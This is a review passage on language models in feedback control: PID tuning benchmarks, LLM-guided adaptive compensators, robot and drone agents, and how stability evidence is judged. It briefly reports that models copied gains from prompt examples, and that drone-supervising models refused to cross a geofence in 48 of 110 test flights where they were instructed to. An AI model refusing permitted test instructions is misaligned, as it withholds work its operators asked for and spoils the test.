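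A reviewer noticed that the prompt still contained the answer in another form. Its example of how to format a reply used proportional gains of 200 and 8, a ratio of 25. Shu and colleagues replaced both gains with 50 and ran five more trials. The ratios in these trials ranged between about 1 and 4, and the spread in cost rose from 0.2 to 1.69.

The average cost, however, fell from 16.9 to 13.9 without the example. The example had made the answers consistent by drawing them all towards a mediocre solution. Two of the five new runs came close to a better solution that the original prompt had never reached, so agreement between runs was a poor guide to quality. The description of the coupling did help, since costs rose to between 18.6 and 27.1 when only a table of numbers replaced it.

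Copying examples from the prompt also explains most of the few successes of the untrained Qwen3-0.6B in *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes*. In 25 of its 31 successes, the gains matched one of those examples. A test plan should therefore change the numbers in the examples and check whether the proposed gains change too.

### A cheap test of coupling

The relative gain array shows how strongly loops interact, using only the steady-state effect of each input on each output. Each entry is an input's effect on an output when the other inputs stay fixed, divided by its effect when the other loops hold their outputs constant.

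On the four tanks, one more volt on pump 1 raises level 1 by 5 mm and level 2 by 29 mm. If a second controller holds level 2 constant, it must lower pump 2's voltage by about 3.6 volts, and level 1 falls by 82 mm. The relative gain is the ratio of these two changes in level 1, 5/(−82), or −0.06. The negative sign means that a level 1 controller that works alone would push the level the wrong way once the other loop is active. A value near 1 means that the other loops make little difference.

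Shu and colleagues propose this number as an early sign of whether a tuner needs help with the structure of the controller:

| Plant | Relative gain for the natural pairing | Successful starts for the local optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Single reactor | 1 | Not needed |
| Two reactors in series | 1.88 | 7 of 7 |
| Three inputs and three outputs | −0.015 | 7 of 20 |
| Four tanks | −0.06 | 0 of 10 |

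The negative relative gains of the two hard plants describe pairings that the benchmark did not use. The standard response to a negative relative gain is to pair the inputs and outputs differently, and Shu and colleagues had already done this. With pump 1 controlling level 2 and pump 2 controlling level 1, the relative gain is 1.06. For the plant with three inputs, it is 1.04 on the pairing they used. Both values are closer to 1 than the 1.88 of the easy reactors.

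The array therefore correctly showed that the natural pairings were a poor choice, but it does not explain why tuning was still hard after the change. It uses only steady-state gains, which contain no information about how fast the tanks respond or whether set points conflict. Engineers can use the array to choose pairings, then start a local optimiser from several different sets of controller gains. If the results differ widely, it may be worth getting a better starting structure from a language model or Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning.

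### Larger models

Much larger models do better on a broader set of tasks. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design*, tested six of them on 132 simulated systems with up to six moving parts. Each model had three attempts per task, with simulator feedback in between, to design either a PID controller or a sliding-mode controller, which uses a plant model to steer the state onto a chosen path.

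| Model | All tasks | PID | Sliding mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.4% | 86.1% | 94.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.3% | 75.0% | 89.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.0% | 40.2% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.1% | 47.2% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.0% | 34.6% | 65.4% |

GPT-5.5 succeeded more than 88% of the time at every system size. As the systems grew from one moving part to six, Gemini's success rate fell by 20 percentage points and GLM's by 26. A strong model can therefore design working controllers for plants much more complex than textbook exercises.

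The standard for success was loose, though. A controller passed if the output stayed within 2% of its target for the last second of a five-second simulation and never overshot by more than 100%, so an output could reach twice its target before settling. Because the benchmark's score leaves out actuator effort, it favours aggressive designs. On the larger systems, GPT-5.5's typical proportional gain was 78, compared with 8 for Qwen. Only 0.2% of Qwen's controllers diverged, but 68% ended too far from the target. GPT-5.5 also capped the controller's output in 98% of its designs, which makes high gains less risky.

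The benchmark compares language models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether a conventional tuner would have done as well. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* does include one, internal model control (IMC), a rule that calculates gains directly from a process model. In all four worked examples, IMC had a lower accumulated error than both large models. In one, the errors were 16.2 for IMC, 23.7 for Qwen3.7-Plus and 29.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The test setup favoured IMC, because the rule had the exact process model and the researchers created the badly tuned starting controllers by distorting IMC's settings. On a plant without a good model, the gap could shrink or reverse.

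Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5.5 to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters that can run on a robot's own computer. They tested it on a real one-joint arm driven by a pneumatic muscle, which is hard to model because it responds differently when filling and emptying. The small model started with a purely proportional controller to see how the arm responded, then added integral and derivative action. It brought the arm to its target in all three trials, with an average overshoot below 1%. A version trained without the reasoning steps succeeded in one of three. The results are encouraging, but three successes in three trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%, and with so few trials the difference between the two versions could be chance.

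### Correcting a controller that already works

An earlier study with the same lead author gives the most favourable evidence for using a language model in adaptive control. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs-guided adaptive compensator*, leave the existing controller u₀ in place and ask the model only for a correction φ:

u = u₀ + φ.

An engineer picks a reference system that responds well. The model receives the step responses of the reference and the plant, compares them, and writes a correction, φ, as a formula or code. After each run, the user gives the model the new response, and the model revises φ. In the comparison version, the model receives the plant's equations and designs a complete adaptive controller.

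| Task | Success with a correction | Average rounds | Success with a complete controller | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumatic arm, one joint | 80% | 5.4 | 20% | 10.2 |
| Pneumatic arm, two joints | 70% | 8.6 | 0% | |
| Humanoid robot | 60% | 8.4 | 10% | 6.2 |

Zhou and colleagues do not report how many trials they ran to get these rates. If they ran ten for each, a gap as large as the one between 80% and 20% would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The advantage of the smaller task therefore looks real. The method also worked on the physical arm in repeated trials with different loads.

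Zhou and colleagues also compared the correction with three other adaptive controllers: one based on a plant model, one that follows a reference model and one based on a neural network. The correction gave the smoothest and most consistent response to changes in load. They acknowledge that they tuned the other controllers reasonably well but not optimally. The language model, however, had several rounds of feedback for each design. A fairer comparison would give each method the same number of trials on the arm.

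In the humanoid test, the researchers could not change the robot's built-in controller, so they used a language model to correct the simulation until it matched the real shoulder's movement. This could make later simulations more realistic, but it doesn't show that the model improved control of the robot.

Their stability analysis covers one correction that the model produced for a simulated plant,

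φ = 20e₁ + 18.5e₂ + I,

where e₁ and e₂ are the differences in position and speed from the reference, and I is the accumulated error. With V = ½(e₁² + e₂²), they obtain

dV/dt = e₂(−19e₁ − 18.5e₂ − I + Δ).

The term Δ collects the remaining differences between the two systems and can be as large as 274. Zhou and colleagues drop I, find where V must fall and conclude that the loop is asymptotically stable within a region. But for positive e₂, their condition requires 19e₁ + 18.5e₂ to exceed 274, so it fails near the target. Asymptotic stability requires the errors to shrink to zero, which the analysis does not show.

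V can even rise far from the target. At e₁ = 20 and e₂ = −1, the formula gives a rate of increase of at least 87. This doesn't mean the loop is unstable, because a returning arm naturally picks up speed, and a different V might work. The calculation also assumes that the command always has the same effect on the plant, but the plant's equations let that effect vary between zero and four times the assumed value.

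Even a complete proof would cover only this φ, not the model's rewriting of φ after each run. This gap matters little if the arm comes to rest between runs. But if an agent replaced φ while the arm was moving, each replacement would switch the controller and would need its own decay rate and jump factor.

### Agents on robots and drones

In robot studies, the agent is further removed from the fast controller. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's o3 choose among ready-made skills such as driving, looking and grasping, while conventional software carried them out. They tested the system on a physical indoor robot with an arm. They adapted it to a farm robot in about a day, but tested that version only in simulation.

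The indoor robot completed some demanding tasks. In one, it had to carry a full box to a table, but it could not place anything on a surface it had not inspected, and it could not inspect a table while holding the box. The agent worked out that the robot should inspect the destination first. In another task, the robot moved all the objects in the room to one table, using the box to make fewer trips.

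The agent's failures resemble those of a slow supervisor. When asked for a tool "to screw with", the agent chose a screwdriver, although its instructions described it as hard to grasp. The planned movement would have hit the table, and a person pressed the emergency stop. The agent also sometimes placed objects using outdated information about the table.

On the farm robot, the agent learned of events only between actions. If the battery ran low just after a long drive began, the robot kept driving away from its charger until the drive ended. The agent's latency includes the rest of the current action, however fast the model is. Tests therefore have to inject events during long actions as well as between actions. Lima and colleagues describe their results qualitatively and give no success rates.

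In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) ran more than 1,000 simulated flights in which language models sent commands to an autopilot. The autopilot kept the aircraft stable, so the tests measured how well the models supervised it. With one of the two autopilots they used, eight of eleven models completed at least 90% of the ordinary missions. A fixed script passed all eight missions it could run, as its designers intended, but it can't interpret a new request in plain language.

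The same models performed differently when the autopilot changed. On a mission that required uploading and flying a route, five models succeeded every time with the first autopilot. With the second, three succeeded every time and three failed every time. Some failures on this mission came from a fault in the researchers' own software, which reported a mission as complete when it was not. Ramos Silva and Burke fixed the fault and repeated the affected flights. Without a log of each tool's output, they would have attributed all of these failures to the models.

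In 110 simulated flights from the same study, the instruction was to hover for about ten seconds, but the actual time ranged from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds. Only 26 flights came within two seconds of the request. All 110 counted as successes because the scoring checked only whether the aircraft reached its altitude and landed. A model without a clock cannot be trusted to keep a six-minute dwell time between changes to the tank's integral gain, so the timer has to be in software.

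For longer missions, it mattered which component tracked progress. When the drone's server held the mission plan, a scripted 37.8-minute flight finished even though the controlling program was absent for four minutes. Three of nine trials succeeded when language models supervised the same kind of mission.

The geofence, a software boundary around the permitted area, held in all 110 trials in which the models were told to cross it. The models refused in 48 of these, so only 62 tested the fence. If those 62 trials were independent, the absence of failures is consistent with a failure rate of up to 4.7%. Counting all 110 would lower that limit to 2.7%.

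### Learned controllers that stay fixed

Some hardware results that look like evidence for agents come from controllers that do not change during operation. *Adaptive Aerial Loco-Manipulation Policy Learning via LLM-Assisted Proactive Task Generation* (2026) describes one such controller, a neural network that flies a drone fitted with a robot arm.

In that study, a language model generated training tasks, and the network's parameters stayed fixed in flight. While the arm moved, the real drone hovered with a typical position error of 3.2 cm, compared with 15.6 cm for a PID controller. The result supports using a language model before operation, when engineers can still test the finished controller.

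*Generalist AI Control* (2026) compares a learned general-purpose controller with a conventional optimal controller designed for each of seven plants. Overshoot was similar and neither left a lasting error, but the learned controller took longer to settle on five of the seven. On the Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, it took 37% longer. The learned controller also flew a real Crazyflie without further training. Its main benefit is that one controller works for many plants.

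### Simulation, hardware and long deployment

Most claims of stability in these studies rest on runs that did not diverge:

| Study | What the researchers observed | Support for stability beyond the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | Simulated runs of 400 seconds | None; they calculate no stability margins |
| Zhou and colleagues, benchmark | Simulated runs of five seconds and three trials on a real arm | None for the designs as a group |
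| Zhou and colleagues, compensator | Simulated runs and trials on a real arm | An incomplete Lyapunov argument for one correction |
| Lima and colleagues | Demonstrations on one real robot and one simulated robot | None for the agent; conventional software controls the movements |
| Ramos Silva and Burke | Simulated and real flights | None for the agent; the autopilot stabilises the aircraft |

A short run can miss a slow instability. With a five-minute dwell time, the tank's oscillations double once a day, so they grow by only about 3% in an hour, which sensor noise would hide. Engineers should check that oscillations shrink from one cycle to the next, as well as that the level stays within its limits.

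Simulation is the best place to do large numbers of runs, inject dangerous faults and try switching patterns chosen to destabilise the loop. If the model is realistic, one diverging run is enough to show that a design can fail. But simulation can't show the effects of dynamics that the model leaves out, such as the fast modes that destabilised the adaptive controllers Rohrs and colleagues studied.

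Hardware trials include those dynamics, along with real delays and worn parts. In one of Lima and colleagues' trials, a cable on the robot's arm pulled tight and triggered the emergency stop, which few simulations would have predicted. The drawback is that hardware trials are few. Ramos Silva and Burke report ten successes in ten real flights of a mission the models had not seen before, with each of five providers' models flying once on each of two aircraft. These results are still compatible with an average failure rate of up to 26%, or up to 78% for any one provider's model, which flew only twice. Slow, inexpensive plants make more trials practical. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control*, use a miniature greenhouse to test both conventional and AI-driven controllers.

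Long deployment is the only direct test of how the loop handles seasonal changes, gradual wear and rare combinations of faults, but it takes the longest to produce evidence. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, engineers need three years without a failure at one plant, or one year without a failure at three similar plants, to show at 95% confidence that the rate is below one a year per plant. The count has to start again if the provider replaces the language model, because the earlier record covers only the old model. During the changeover, engineers can run the new model alongside the loop without letting it change anything, and compare its proposals with the old model's.
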